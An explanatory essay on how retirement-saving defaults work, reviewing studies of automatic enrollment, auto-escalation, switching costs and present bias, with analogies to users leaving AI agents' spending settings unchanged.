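Suppose a company hires two people at $50,000 a year. It automatically enrolls one of them at 3% of pay, and she never changes the rate. The other has to sign up himself, puts it off for a year and then chooses 6%. After two years, each has contributed $3,000, even though she started a year earlier. From the third year, she falls behind him.

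Persistence figures measure whether people stay at a default, not whether the default changes how much they end up with. To test for that effect, researchers have to compare people who had a default with similar people who had none, and follow both groups long enough that the second could catch up.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. If a user leaves a standing instruction to buy groceries in place for a year, the agent may spend thousands of dollars, but she would have bought most of those groceries anyway. The instruction's effect on her spending is the difference between what the agent spends and what she would have spent herself. How long she leaves it in place does not measure that difference.

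### How to measure what a default adds

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi and colleagues examined nine US companies that changed their 401(k) rules between 2003 and 2011. Four introduced automatic enrollment alone, two added auto-escalation to existing automatic enrollment, and three introduced both at once. The new rules covered only new employees, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They tracked contribution rates for up to five years.

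They calculated an "equivalent constant contribution rate" for each employee, which is the steady share of pay that would have produced the same retirement savings from that job if the employer had added nothing and the employee had withdrawn nothing. They used this rate rather than simply comparing account balances because a balance also depends on the stock market and on the default fund that usually comes with automatic enrollment.

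The calculation begins with the employee's contributions each month, adds the part of the match that she keeps, and assumes a 5% annual return. Her balance at the end of month *t*, as a fraction of her annual pay, is

*b*<sub>*t*</sub> = 1.05<sup>1/12</sup> × *b*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *c*<sub>*t*</sub>(1 + *m*<sub>*t*</sub>*v*) / 12

where *c* is her contribution rate, *m* is the employer's match per dollar contributed, and *v* is the share of the match that has vested by the time she leaves. The researchers also subtract any withdrawals. For people who leave the company, they subtract the average share that leavers with similar balances took in cash. If *b*<sub>*T*</sub> remains after *T* months, the equivalent constant rate is

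*c*\* = 12 × (1.05<sup>1/12</sup> − 1) / (1.05<sup>*T*/12</sup> − 1) × *b*<sub>*T*</sub>

The table applies the study's average withdrawal rates to a hypothetical automatically enrolled employee who earns $50,000 and always contributes 3%, with three possible departure dates. Her employer adds 50 cents for each dollar she contributes, but she keeps the match only if she stays for more than three years.

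| She leaves after | Vested balance | Average share withdrawn in cash | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $760 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 2 years | $3,140 | 49% | 1.5% |
| 6 years | $15,650 | 38% | 2.8% |

Her contribution rate is 3% throughout, so a persistence study would record her as staying at the default in all three cases. If she leaves after six months, though, almost nothing remains for retirement. She was enrolled without doing anything, and because her balance is under $1,000, her employer may also cash it out without her doing anything.

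Choi and colleagues then averaged these rates over everyone in each group, including people who left before the default could affect them. For employees still at the company after five years, they simulated how much longer each would stay. The difference between the two groups gives the long-run effect of the policy if people move between employers with identical plans and behave the same way in every job.

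That last condition is a strong one, because the average new employee was between 30 and 38, depending on the company, and someone who cashes out a small account at 30 may well keep a larger one at 50. But the researchers also made assumptions that favor the default, for example that money an employee moved to another retirement account stayed there until retirement.

### From 2.6% of pay to 0.6%

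The estimated effect in the table shrinks as the researchers count more of what happens after enrollment. Each figure is the increase in saving as a percentage of pay, adjusted for age, sex, salary and length of service.

| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrollment only (4 companies) | Auto-escalation only (2) | Both (3) | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year behavior, assuming 85% accept auto-escalation | 2.20% | 1.82% | 3.50% | 2.55% |
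| Actual acceptance of the first scheduled rise | 2.20% | 0.82% | 3.12% | 2.20% |
| Five years of contribution choices | 1.84% | 0.66% | 2.41% | 1.77% |
| Loss of unvested matches | 1.48% | 0.60% | 1.84% | 1.41% |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.62% | 0.23% | 0.81% | 0.60% |

For someone earning $50,000 a year, the average effect falls from about $1,300 a year to $300. Over 40 years at a constant salary and a 5% return, $1,300 a year would grow to about $157,000, and $300 a year to about $36,000.

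The top row is what a reader might have predicted from the early research, which covered shorter periods and found that most people accepted auto-escalation. Replacing the assumed 85% acceptance rate with the actual rate lowers the nine-company average by about 0.35 percentage points.

Later contribution choices remove another 0.43 points, for different reasons at different companies. At two of the four companies that introduced only automatic enrollment, employees hired before the change gradually caught up by raising their contribution rates faster than later hires. At another, both groups raised their rates at nearly the same pace for five years. At the companies with auto-escalation, employees with scheduled increases did not pull ahead, because employees without them raised their own rates almost as quickly.

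Employees forfeit unvested matches when they leave, which takes away a further 0.36 points. At four of the nine companies, employees kept none of the match unless they stayed more than three years. Depending on the company, between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years.

Withdrawals account for the largest drop, 0.81 points. On average, departing employees took 42% of their balances in cash. People with similar balances withdrew similar shares whether or not the company had enrolled them automatically. But automatic enrollment created more small accounts, which people are especially likely to cash out.

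These amounts depend partly on the order in which the researchers subtracted the losses. Withdrawals would account for even more of the decline if the researchers had subtracted them first. In the order they used, unvested matches and withdrawals account for about 60% of the total decline, and neither requires an employee to change her contribution rate. Most of the default's apparent benefit can therefore disappear even while the setting stays the same.

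One large, low-wage company began automatically enrolling new employees at 2% of pay. By their fourth month, the share contributing at that rate, the usual measure of a default's success, was 68 percentage points higher than among earlier hires, but the long-run effect on saving was only 0.17% of pay. The default rate was low, about a fifth of new employees left before it could affect them, and around 80% left within five years. Those who had been enrolled automatically withdrew an average of 67% of their savings when they left.

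At a company with a 5% default, the long-run effect was only 0.08%, partly because employees there already tended to save a lot. One year after hiring, employees with automatic enrollment were still more likely to participate, but their average contribution rate was only slightly higher. Choi and colleagues infer that the default led some people to save less than they otherwise would have. However, the study included only about 500 of the company's employees, so this estimate of the long-run effect is very imprecise.

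### How far to trust the smaller estimate

The 0.6% average gives that company the same weight as one with more than 62,000 employees in the study. The results range from 0.08% to 1.37% of pay, and nine companies cannot represent the whole country. The 0.2% figure for auto-escalation alone is particularly uncertain. It comes from two companies and would be 0.7% without the adjustment for differences between employees, largely because one company's later hires earned more than its earlier ones.

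Larger samples do support the general pattern. Choi and colleagues cite records from the benefits administrator Alight, which cover more than 2 million savers. In those records, 40% of departing workers cashed out their whole account. In Vanguard plans with automatic features, 29% of new employees had left after one year and 52% after three. About 30% of departures from Vanguard plans happened before the employer match had fully vested.

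A Columbia University statistics blog also covered the findings. The headline of its post, *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), called automatic enrollment the "crown jewel" of nudge research and reported that its effect had shrunk by 76%. That figure is the fall in the estimated gain in retirement saving, not in the estimated number of people who stay at the default.

Some people can also benefit more than a small average gain suggests. At the four companies that introduced only automatic enrollment, the share of employees who built up no retirement savings fell by 25 percentage points if withdrawals are ignored, and by 12 points if they are counted. So some workers kept savings they would not otherwise have had, while many others saved about as much as they would have without the default.

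Withdrawing money can also be a reasonable choice. A person who loses her job may need $700 for rent more than she needs it for retirement, even after tax and a penalty. Choi and colleagues measured what remained in retirement accounts and did not try to determine whether employees were better off.

### Whether savers accept scheduled increases

Auto-escalation gives savers a new occasion to act. Someone who ignored the original 3% contribution rate might still object when her employer plans to raise it to 4%. In a wider group of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

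| Group | First increase | Second increase | Third increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 plans, all current employees | 43% | 36% | 29% |
| 21 plans, employees below the maximum default rate | 54% | 48% | 39% |
| Vanguard plans | 63% | 63% | 60% |
| OregonSaves, previously passive savers | 47% | no data | no data |

The second row excludes people already contributing at least as much as the schedule would eventually require. They had nothing to accept, so excluding them better shows how people respond to an actual increase. Even among the remaining people, only about half accepted the first increase.

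The researchers could not see whether employees had signed up for auto-escalation or declined it, so they counted employees as accepting if their contribution rate rose by one percentage point in the scheduled month. This count includes some people who chose a one-point rise themselves and others who refused one year but rejoined later. Contribution records were missing for more than half the employees in some plans, and acceptance of the first increase ranged from 14% to 87%. The average is therefore a poor guide to acceptance at any particular company.

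The figure is still far below the 85% that earlier research suggested. That research mostly checked for opt-outs some time before people's first increase was due, so it could have missed employees who cancelled in the last few weeks, when the higher deduction was about to appear in their paychecks.

Vanguard's rates are higher, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample, though they did not test this directly. How each administrator's website handles contribution changes may also matter. At Vanguard, an employee who changes her rate sees a screen with her previous auto-escalation choice already selected. Two other administrators, Voya and Empower, cancel future increases when she makes a change. A saver who raises her rate from 3% to 5% could therefore stay on the schedule with one administrator and drop off it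 with another, even if she has no particular opinion about auto-escalation.

OregonSaves is a state program that automatically enrolls workers in individual retirement accounts. State programs of this kind have no employer match, according to *Nudging Policies and Retirement Saving* (2025), so a worker who declines an increase gives up no employer money. Yet the 47% acceptance rate for increases is close to the 40% at the five companies with auto-escalation in the main study, all of which offered a match. Low acceptance is evidently not confined to a few unusual employers, but the comparison does not prove that matches are unimportant, because the workers and rules also differ in other ways.

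Choi and colleagues also recalculated their savings estimates using Vanguard's higher acceptance rates. The gain rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of pay where companies had added auto-escalation alone, and from 0.8% to 1.1% where they had introduced both policies together. These figures are probably too high because they assume none of the additional people who accepted would have raised their contributions on their own.

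An AI agent's provider might similarly raise a user's spending limit every year unless she declined. Leaving the original limit alone would not show that she would accept the increases, especially if she received a clear notice before each one.

### After three years, and in the next job

The gains can fade even among people who never change jobs. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from more than 100 US plans and a representative group of British workers. He found the familiar large effects on participation and contributions after 12 months. After 36 months, the effects had weakened and the average increase in saving was modest, although automatic enrollment still significantly reduced inequality in savings.

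Choukhmane's main US comparison followed people who stayed with the same employer, so departures and cash withdrawals cannot explain why the effect of automatic enrollment shrank over time. Employees who were not automatically enrolled had time to sign up and contribute more. In a draft of the paper, Choukhmane (2019) reported that the median employee who had to sign up caught up within three years with the median automatically enrolled employee in total contributions.

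Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* compares the contribution rates of employees with and without automatic enrollment. In plans with a 3% default and auto-escalation, those with automatic enrollment had higher rates in 54% of comparisons in their first year, but only 41% in their third. In plans with a 6% default, that share fell from 44% to 26%, and many of the remaining comparisons were ties. The higher default thus did not prevent the other employees from catching up.

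An employee who waits a year to join does not necessarily lose a year's worth of saving, because she can contribute more later and collect more of the match then. Choukhmane could therefore explain the observed behavior with a switching cost of about $250, much less than earlier estimates.

He also studied British workers who changed jobs while the country was introducing automatic enrollment in stages. Some moved from an employer that already had to enroll them to one that did not. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the pension than other new employees at the same company, and contributed 0.55 percentage points less of their pay. If automatic enrollment had taught people a lasting habit of saving, they should have been more likely to join.

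Choukhmane interprets the drop as a response to having already saved more. These workers may instead have known about the policy and expected their new employer to enroll them soon. The drop appeared larger where the employer was due to start automatic enrollment within a year, but the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. When the new employer already had automatic enrollment, he found no significant drop. This fits the assumption by Choi and colleagues that people behave similarly when they move between identical plans, but it suggests that the effect depends more on the next job's rules than on a habit formed in the last job.

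No study has followed automatically enrolled workers for a full career, so estimates of the lifetime effect come from models. According to Choukhmane's summary for MIT Sloan, his model predicts almost no long-term effect on wealth except among the lowest earners. That prediction depends on how people save, borrow and change jobs over several decades, and is less certain than his observations at 12 and 36 months.

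### What people lose by opting out

Britain's minimum total contribution rose from 2% of pay to 5% and then 8%. Choi and colleagues cite government figures through 2021 that show no significant increase in opt-outs as this happened, in contrast to the American refusals of auto-escalation.

Opting out also became more expensive, because the employer's minimum contribution rose from 1% of pay to 2% and then 3%. A worker with £20,000 of pensionable pay who opted out would have given up £200 a year from her employer at first, and £600 a year once the minimum reached 3%.

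But the amount from the worker's side rose even faster, from £200 to £1,000, so the employer's contribution fell from £1 to 60 pence for each pound from her side. A worker short of cash therefore had a stronger reason to leave than before, even though she would lose more employer money. The growing employer contribution probably helped to keep people in, but it is unlikely to fully explain why they stayed.

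British workers also had fewer choices. The default was the lowest contribution the rules allowed, so someone who was happy at 5% but not at 8% had to accept the increase or leave the pension. An American who declines a rise from 3% to 4% can stay at 3% and keep her existing match. The British figures may therefore include many people who disliked the increase but accepted it to stay in the pension.

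Even when people stay in a pension, their total wealth may rise by less than their pension savings. Choi and colleagues cite research finding that extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the pension saving created by automatic enrollment. It also found that the people enrolled were more likely to have a mortgage and less likely to fall into financial distress, so the extra borrowing was not clearly a sign of trouble.

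In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter report the reverse of the American result in Germany. When the country introduced automatic enrollment for low-income employees in its public pension system, most of them opted out, yet participation still rose by 23 percentage points. A default can thus have a substantial effect even when most people reject it, because the effect depends on how many of those who stay would not have joined on their own.

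The German default had a stronger effect on people who did not know whether they were enrolled. At least some of those who stayed had not decided to accept the pension, because they did not know they had it. If an AI provider switched on a spending permission by default and most users switched it off, those who never noticed it would still be exposed to whatever the agent bought, so the high revocation rate would not show that all users were in control.

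## Why savers stay with a default

Some savers are unaware of the default, like the German employees who did not know they were in the public pension. Others know their settings but find them a nuisance to change, keep putting it off, can't work out what would suit them better, or trust the employer's choice. Several of these causes may apply to one person. To separate them, researchers have estimated how large the obstacle to changing must be, run experiments that remove one obstacle at a time, and looked at which kinds of people stay.

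### The switching cost

Economists usually start by assuming that a saver changes a setting only if her gain from the best alternative exceeds the switching cost, *k*. If *k* is $250, she stays at 3% when moving to 6% is worth $200 to her, but moves when it is worth $300.

Choukhmane writes the rule as a comparison between two values. For a worker with pay *w* and a default contribution rate *d*, staying at the default is worth

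*u*((1 − *d*)*w*) + *δV*(*d*)

and moving to another rate *s* is worth

*u*((1 − *s*)*w* − *k*) + *δV*(*s*)

where *u* is the satisfaction she gets from her current take-home pay, *V* is the value of her future given what she saves now, and *δ* is the weight she puts on that future. Changing the rate therefore feels like losing *k* dollars from her pay once. The new rate then continues at no further cost.

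Choukhmane estimated *k* by simulating workers over their whole lives and finding the value that made the simulated workers behave most like real employees hired just before and just after their companies introduced automatic enrollment. The published article gives about $250, and the main estimate in its appendix is $235.

Earlier estimates of the switching cost were much higher. An employee who earns $40,000 and stays out of a plan that matches half of contributions up to 6% of pay gives up $1,200 a year. If the switching cost is the only thing stopping her, it must be more than $1,200. According to Choukhmane's 2019 draft, Stefano DellaVigna used this kind of calculation to put the minimum above $1,000, and Douglas Bernheim and colleagues estimated an average of around $2,000 from workers' first few quarters in the job.

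Choukhmane's estimate is lower because it takes into account that employees can catch up later. Suppose the employee is content to save an average of 3% a year. If she contributes nothing in the first year and 6% in the second, she collects the same $1,200 of match over two years as a colleague who contributes 3% in both. The argument is weaker for someone who wanted to save 6% every year. The employer matches nothing above 6%, so she cannot recover the match she missed in the first year.

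Besides filling in a form, the $250 covers the effort of paying attention, seeking advice and finding a better rate, as well as any tendency to delay. When Choukhmane added a strong present bias to the model as a separate feature, his estimate of the remaining cost fell to $179. The estimate depends a good deal on the model's assumptions, ranging from $99 to $383 in other versions, but it remains far below $2,000.

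A fixed cost may also help explain why lower-paid employees stay at defaults more often. $250 is 1.25% of a year's pay for someone earning $20,000, but 0.25% for someone earning $100,000. Choukhmane tried a version of the model in which the cost rose in proportion to earnings, as it might if the main cost were the saver's time. That version produced too weak a link between low pay and staying at the default.

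### How a saver can put off a change for years

Even $250 seems a lot to pay to avoid a phone call. Present bias could explain how a smaller obstacle has a large effect, because the saver makes the effort to change today and receives the benefits later.

The employee in the earlier example earns $50,000, contributes 3%, and would get another $750 a year from her employer if she contributed 6%. Each month she waits, she loses a future benefit *b* of $62.50. Suppose changing the rate takes *c* = $250 worth of effort today, and she gives everything later than today a weight of 0.7. The $250 is only an illustration, since Choukhmane's estimate comes from a different model and may already include some of the effect of delay.

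If she acts today, the effort counts in full, at $250. If she acts next month, she will face the same $250 and will also have lost $62.50, but today she counts that future total as only 0.7 × $312.50, or about $219, so she prefers to wait. A month later the effort is immediate again, so she makes the same comparison and waits again.

She waits whenever

0.7(*c* + *b*) < *c*

With *c* at $250, she waits whenever *b* is below about $107 a month. Without present bias, she would see no advantage in waiting, because acting now would cost $250 and waiting would cost $312.50. If the benefits lasted 36 months, she would also act at once for anything above about $7 a month, because 36 × $7 is just over $250.

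At $62.50 a month, the present-biased saver can therefore lose $2,250 over three years while avoiding a $250 task. She keeps putting the task off without ever deciding that it isn't worth doing. At the start, by her own reckoning, changing the rate today is worth $1,325 more than never changing it, but changing it next month looks about $31 better still.

This depends on her believing that she will act next month. Economists call such a person naive about her present bias. If she knew her habits, she would accept a delay of one month but not of two, since 0.7 × ($250 + $125) is more than $250, so she would act this month or next.

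Deadlines can help the naive saver too. If the company accepted changes only once a year, waiting would lose her the whole $750, and the delayed cost would count for 0.7 × $1,000, or $700, so she would make the change today. Letting savers change at any time can make it easier for them to put the change off, even though it sounds like a protection.

Effort worth far less than $250 can keep a saver in the default. If she can put the task off until tomorrow, waiting a day costs her only about $2, so a nuisance worth $5 is enough to make tomorrow look better. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) model the extreme case in retirement saving, where the effort of leaving the default is "vanishingly small but strictly positive."

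The fact that people keep a setting for a long time is poor evidence that it is hard to change. Someone using an AI agent might leave an unsuitable spending limit in place for months even if the app lets her change it in seconds.

### When the decision itself is difficult

Before automatic enrollment, employees at the health company that Madrian and Shea studied had to choose both a contribution rate and a mix of funds to join the plan. A young employee might not have known what a 401(k) was, let alone how a stable value fund differed from a money market fund. Psychologists have found that the more complicated a decision is, the more people put it off.

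Automatic enrollment made joining much simpler. A new employee could compare one ready-made package with not saving at all, and leave other decisions for later. Madrian and Shea point out that opting out is simpler than choosing a better rate and fund. That may be why employees who opted out acted much sooner than those who changed their settings.

Participation among employees who had to enroll themselves also rose with length of service, most steeply among those under 30, who probably had the most to learn. But Madrian and Shea acknowledge that younger employees may also have been short of cash at first and joined as their pay rose. Payroll records alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

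### The experiment in Afghanistan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested several of these explanations on 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Roshan already paid them through their phones, and for the study it gave each employee a savings account that could receive up to 10% of their salary every month.

The researchers randomly gave half of the employees a default contribution rate of 5% and the other half a default of 0%. They randomly set the employer's match at 0%, 25% or 50% of what the employee saved. Employees could change their contribution rate at any time, but not their match. They could also withdraw their own money at any time, but lost the match if they did so during the six-month trial.

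The table shows the share of employees who were contributing after two months.

| Employer match | 0% default | 5% default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |
| All employees | 28% | 68% |

The 5% default raised participation by 40 percentage points. The researchers assigned it at random, so differences between the employees cannot easily explain the increase, though they might if a company had changed its rules from one year to the next.

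Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that the default raised participation about as much as a 50% match, which would have cost Roshan about $88 per employee. It raised the average contribution rate only about as much as a 25% match, partly because most people who signed up on their own chose the 10% maximum.

#### Ruling out advice and reducing effort

Roshan told employees that a lottery had decided their default, so they had little reason to read it as the company's advice. Only six of the 472 employees who could have chosen to move to 5% did so. When the researchers asked employees why they had stayed at their default, nobody mentioned the employer. Some people may have doubted the lottery, since only 75% of those in the final survey said they believed the matches were random. Even so, a default can evidently have a large effect without most people thinking it is a recommendation.

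Changing the rate took little effort. Employees could tell the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message, and all of them had attended an hour of training. In a later survey, 87% said they fully understood the account, and over 70% knew that they could change their rate by calling human resources. The rest may not have known, so the researchers had reduced the practical effort but not eliminated it.

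#### Reminders and financial help

Every payday, employees received a text message showing how much had gone into the savings account. Changes rose slightly the day after the first payday, which suggests that some people noticed the deduction only when it reduced their pay. By the end of February, changes had almost stopped.

The researchers then tried to get the remaining employees to leave the default. They surveyed a random half of the staff by phone each month about their finances. A random group received a text message with their current contribution rate and the number to call to change it. Human resources offered another random group a phone consultation on how the account worked and how much they would accumulate at different rates. Employees could change their rate during the call.

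| Event | Employees | Share who changed their rate that day or the next |
|---|---|---|
| First payday | 943 | 2.3% |
| Later paydays | 936 | 0.2% |
| Phone survey | 441 | 0.7% |
| Text reminder | 224 | 2.7% |
| Offer of a consultation | 469 | 11.5% |

A two-day count would miss anyone who saw the text and called a week later, but a separate comparison of employees who did and did not receive the reminder also found no clear effect. Offering a consultation worked better. About 6% of employees who were not offered one changed their rate after February, and the offer raised that share by about 9 percentage points.

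Of the 295 employees who had a consultation, 95 asked for help calculating what they would save at different rates. About half of those 95 changed their rate, compared with 7 of the other 200. This suggests that having to do the calculations had deterred people from changing their rate. However, employees chose whether to ask for help, and those already thinking of saving more had more reason to ask.

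The consultation also combined help with the decision, a phone conversation with a person and the chance to make the change immediately. Testing separate versions of the call, one offering only calculations and another offering only an immediate change, could have shown which part mattered most. Blumenstock and colleagues say that information or the extra attention may have played some part.

#### The evidence for delay

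At the end of the trial, the researchers measured present bias by asking employees to choose between real payments on different dates. After two months, employees with a strong present bias had been about 9 percentage points more likely to stay at the default than those at the opposite end of the scale. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for pay, education, patience about the more distant future and other differences. A simpler survey measure, taken before the trial, gave similar results.

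Present bias alone, however, explained less than 1% of the variation in which employees stayed with the default. Choices about money may also be an imperfect measure of how people put off a tedious task, especially if they are short of cash.

Blumenstock and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They offered some employees a consultation immediately and others a consultation a week later. If people like to postpone mental effort, more should accept the later consultation. 79% accepted the later one and 73% the immediate one, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The difference was about 18 points larger among present-biased employees, but that result also became statistically uncertain after a fuller set of adjustments.

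The researchers conclude that present bias and the difficulty of working out a savings plan explain much of the default effect. For example, one employee told them that he had meant to change his rate in each of the previous six months but had never found time to think through what it would do to his monthly budget.

The evidence that difficulty matters is stronger than the evidence on delay, because the offer of help was randomly assigned and clearly changed behavior. Neither result explains every employee's behavior. By the last month, 51% of the employees still at the company had never changed their rate, despite the training, messages and offers of help. Some told the researchers that they couldn't afford to save, didn't want to take part or were satisfied with the default.

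The account also differed from a pension. The trial lasted six months, involved no choice of investments and let employees withdraw their savings easily. The employees earned a median of about $5,400 a year, far above the Afghan average. The exact percentages may not carry over to an American 401(k), although the default effect was similar in size to those in earlier studies from richer countries.

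### Taking the default as advice

The lottery shows that savers can stay with a default without taking it as advice. In an ordinary workplace, the employer chooses the default on purpose, so some savers may still stay because they take it as advice.

The best evidence comes from the health company Madrian and Shea studied, which made a money market fund the default only for new employees. Earlier hires had no default and had to choose their own funds. Those who joined the plan before the change rarely put all their money in the money market fund, but those who joined afterward did so much more often.

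Inertia can't explain this, because these employees had to choose a fund. Madrian and Shea think the most plausible explanation is that some employees took the default as the company's view of a good investment. These employees may have heard about the default from the company or from newly hired colleagues.

People who had waited a year or more to join may also have been less confident investors, who would have picked a cautious fund anyway. The comparison was not randomized, so it cannot rule this out, although the timing of the change makes the advice explanation plausible. The comparison also cannot show how many of the savers who stayed at 3% saw that number as a recommendation.

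Another possibility is anchoring, in which a person starts from a number she has seen and adjusts too little. A saver might believe that her employer picked 3% for no good reason and still find that 4% feels ambitious. Anchoring could explain why some employees who changed their funds kept the 3% rate, but it is less convincing for older hires, who had to pick from a list of funds with no starting allocation to adjust.

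If an AI agent's provider suggests a monthly spending limit of $500, a user may accept it because she thinks the provider knows what is normal. She has then made a decision, but a badly informed one if the provider picked $500 to encourage more purchases.

### Who stays passive

Using survey data, Brown, Farrell and Weisbenner (2016) found that people who tended to procrastinate were more likely to stay in a default pension. The default was a traditional plan that pays a set benefit, and the alternative was an individual account.

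That result fits the account of delay given above, but Blumenstock and colleagues point out that it has two possible explanations. A person who stays may have planned to switch but failed to follow through because of present bias, or she may care so little about the distant future that switching never seemed worthwhile. Their study in Afghanistan measured the two traits separately, and only present bias predicted who stayed.

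In *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?*, Goda and co-authors found that the traits that predict saving behavior depend on the enrollment system. When employees had to sign up themselves, financial literacy helped predict how much they contributed and whether they made active choices. Under automatic enrollment, present bias was the most important behavioral predictor of contributions.

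One possible reason is that signing up requires a person to understand what she is missing. Once her employer has enrolled her, she can save without that knowledge, and she differs from her colleagues mainly in whether she gets around to improving the settings. The results also suggest that automatic enrollment raises saving mainly among people with low financial literacy, if the survey relationships are causal.

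In Afghanistan, employees who did better on a three-question test of careful reasoning were more likely to leave the default. With each additional correct answer, employees were about 6 percentage points less likely to stay. Pay made no measurable difference there, unlike at the American companies. Low pay may therefore matter in the United States partly because it is associated with other factors, such as less experience of financial decisions or a smaller gain from changing.

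### What happens when the setting or the situation changes

The causes are easier to tell apart when something changes. The table shows what each cause would lead savers to do if it acted alone.

| Cause | Changing becomes easier | A reminder arrives | The default gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | More savers change | Little effect | Savers leave once the loss exceeds the effort |
| Delay | More savers change, perhaps suddenly | Little effect without a deadline | Savers leave once each month's loss is large enough |
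| Inattention | No effect until they look | Many savers change | No effect unless they notice |
| Difficulty of deciding | Little effect from a shorter form, more from help with the sums | Little effect | Savers leave if the default is plainly wrong for them |
| Default as advice | Little effect | Little effect, or more trust in the default | Savers follow the new default while they trust the employer |

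The saver in the delay example shows why a small improvement can have a sudden effect. At $62.50 a month, she waits as long as the task costs her more than about $146. If a simpler process cut the cost from $250 to $160, she would still wait, and the improvement would appear to have failed. A further cut to $140 would make her act the same day.

The Afghan employees already received a message every payday, so they learned little from another reminder. The same reminder might do much more for people who have not looked at an account in years. A weak response to reminders in one setting therefore does not prove that inattention is unimportant in another, and a company that wants to test its own users has to know how much they noticed beforehand.

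Choukhmane tested what happens when the default moves farther from what some savers want by comparing 101 US plans that raised their default contribution rate with 245 that did not. When the default rose by three percentage points, new employees' average contribution rate rose by about 1.5 points of pay. But participation fell by about 1.6 percentage points, and the share contributing more than zero but less than the old default rose by about 3 points.

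A switching cost can produce this pattern. An employee who would like to save 1% may tolerate a 3% default because the difference isn't worth the trouble. If the default is 6%, the difference is large enough that she switches to 1%, so the higher default reduces her saving from 3% to 1%. Choukhmane notes similar reactions to higher suggested amounts for charitable gifts and taxi tips.

Anchoring should have the opposite effect, because a higher default should pull people's choices upward. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, should also push choices upward. Choosing 5% feels like giving up take-home pay when the default is 3%, but like getting some back when the default is 6%. Raising the default from 3% to 6% should therefore make rates of 4% or 5% more attractive and lead fewer people to choose 1% or 2%.

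These results show that some savers who had looked content at 3% were there only because leaving wasn't worth the trouble. But the employees who dropped to low rates were a small minority, and many of those who moved up to the new rate may have treated the default as an anchor or as advice.

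## What an unchanged setting says about approval and control

Suppose that at each of two companies, 90% of employees are still at the default contribution rate after a year. At the first company, those 90% are happy with the rate and the other 10% have changed it. At the second, only 20% are happy with the rate, 70% are unhappy but have never got around to changing it, and 10% have changed it. The payroll records look the same at both companies.

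If *c* is the share of people who are content with a setting, then

persistence = *c* × (share of contented people who keep it) + (1 − *c*) × (share of discontented people who keep it)

Payroll records give only the total. To work back to *c*, a researcher also needs to know how readily discontented people leave.

### How much to infer from silence

Consider a group of users who have each allowed an AI agent to spend up to $150 a week on groceries. Half of them are content with those terms, and 98% of the contented users keep them through the first month. The other 2% make a change for some unrelated reason, such as moving house. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a user who kept the terms is content:

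(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × *k*)

where *k* is the share of discontented users who also kept them.

| Discontented users who keep the terms (*k*) | All users who keep them | Chance that a user who kept them is content | Chance that a user who changed them is discontented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91.5% | 54% | 88% |
| 50% | 74% | 66% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 98% |

If 85% of discontented users keep the terms, learning that a user kept them raises the chance that she is content only from 50% to 54%. If 20% keep them, the chance rises to 83%. Persistence is also highest in the 85% case, so a provider could report that more than nine in ten users kept the terms while knowing almost nothing about whether they approved. A change is much better evidence of what a user thinks of the terms, because contented users rarely make one.

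A setting left unchanged for longer can be stronger evidence that the user is content, but only if discontented users keep getting chances to change it. If half of users started out content, and 15% of the remaining discontented users and 2% of the remaining contented ones changed the setting each month, a user who had kept it for a year would be about 85% likely to be content. But if the discontented users who kept the setting through the first month never look at it, another 11 months without a change adds no evidence that anyone is content.

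### Making everyone choose

A company can find out what silent employees want by requiring an answer. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large financial services company that had done this, though not as an experiment. Until November 1997, new full-time employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k). The form came in a packet with legally required tax and employment papers, and the human resources department reminded anyone who forgot it. About 5% failed to return it, and the company treated them as having declined.

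The company then replaced the paper forms with a phone line. New employees had to call to join, and those who did nothing stayed out. The researchers compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69% of the 1997 group, who had to answer, were in the plan, compared with 41% of the 1998 group, who didn't.

When the company required an answer, 31 of every 100 employees stayed out of the plan, compared with 59 when it didn't. If the two groups wanted the same things, about 31 of those 59, or 53%, would have stayed out anyway, and the other 28 would have joined if they had been made to decide. Knowing that an employee had said nothing would therefore raise the chance that she preferred to stay out from 31% to just 53%.

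An unchanged setting became better evidence of what an employee wanted as time passed. The gap between the groups narrowed to 17 percentage points after 24 months and 5 points after 42. The second group took 30 months to reach the first group's three-month participation rate, which suggests that many employees who had not enrolled were putting off the decision rather than refusing.

Under the old system, employees also expected to wait until January 1 if they missed the 30-day window, and that deadline alone could have led some to enroll sooner. But if the deadline explained the whole difference, the two groups should have matched after a year, and they did not. The company also added loans and more investment options when it introduced the phone line. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made the plan more attractive, so their estimate is probably too low. However, they could not separate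 the effect of requiring a choice from any effect of moving from paper to phone.

Some people may also have joined because the form and the reminders made it seem that the company wanted them to. And joining was an unusually good deal, since in 1997 and 1998 the company added as much as $1.50 for each dollar an employee contributed, on up to 5% of pay. Employees with a less generous match might have answered differently.

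After adjusting for pay, age, sex and marital status, Carroll and colleagues found that the contribution rates people chose under the deadline were similar on average to the rates the other group had reached after 30 months, and varied less. The similar averages suggest that being forced to decide didn't make people careless, but the researchers acknowledge that less variation could also mean that people paid less attention to their own circumstances.

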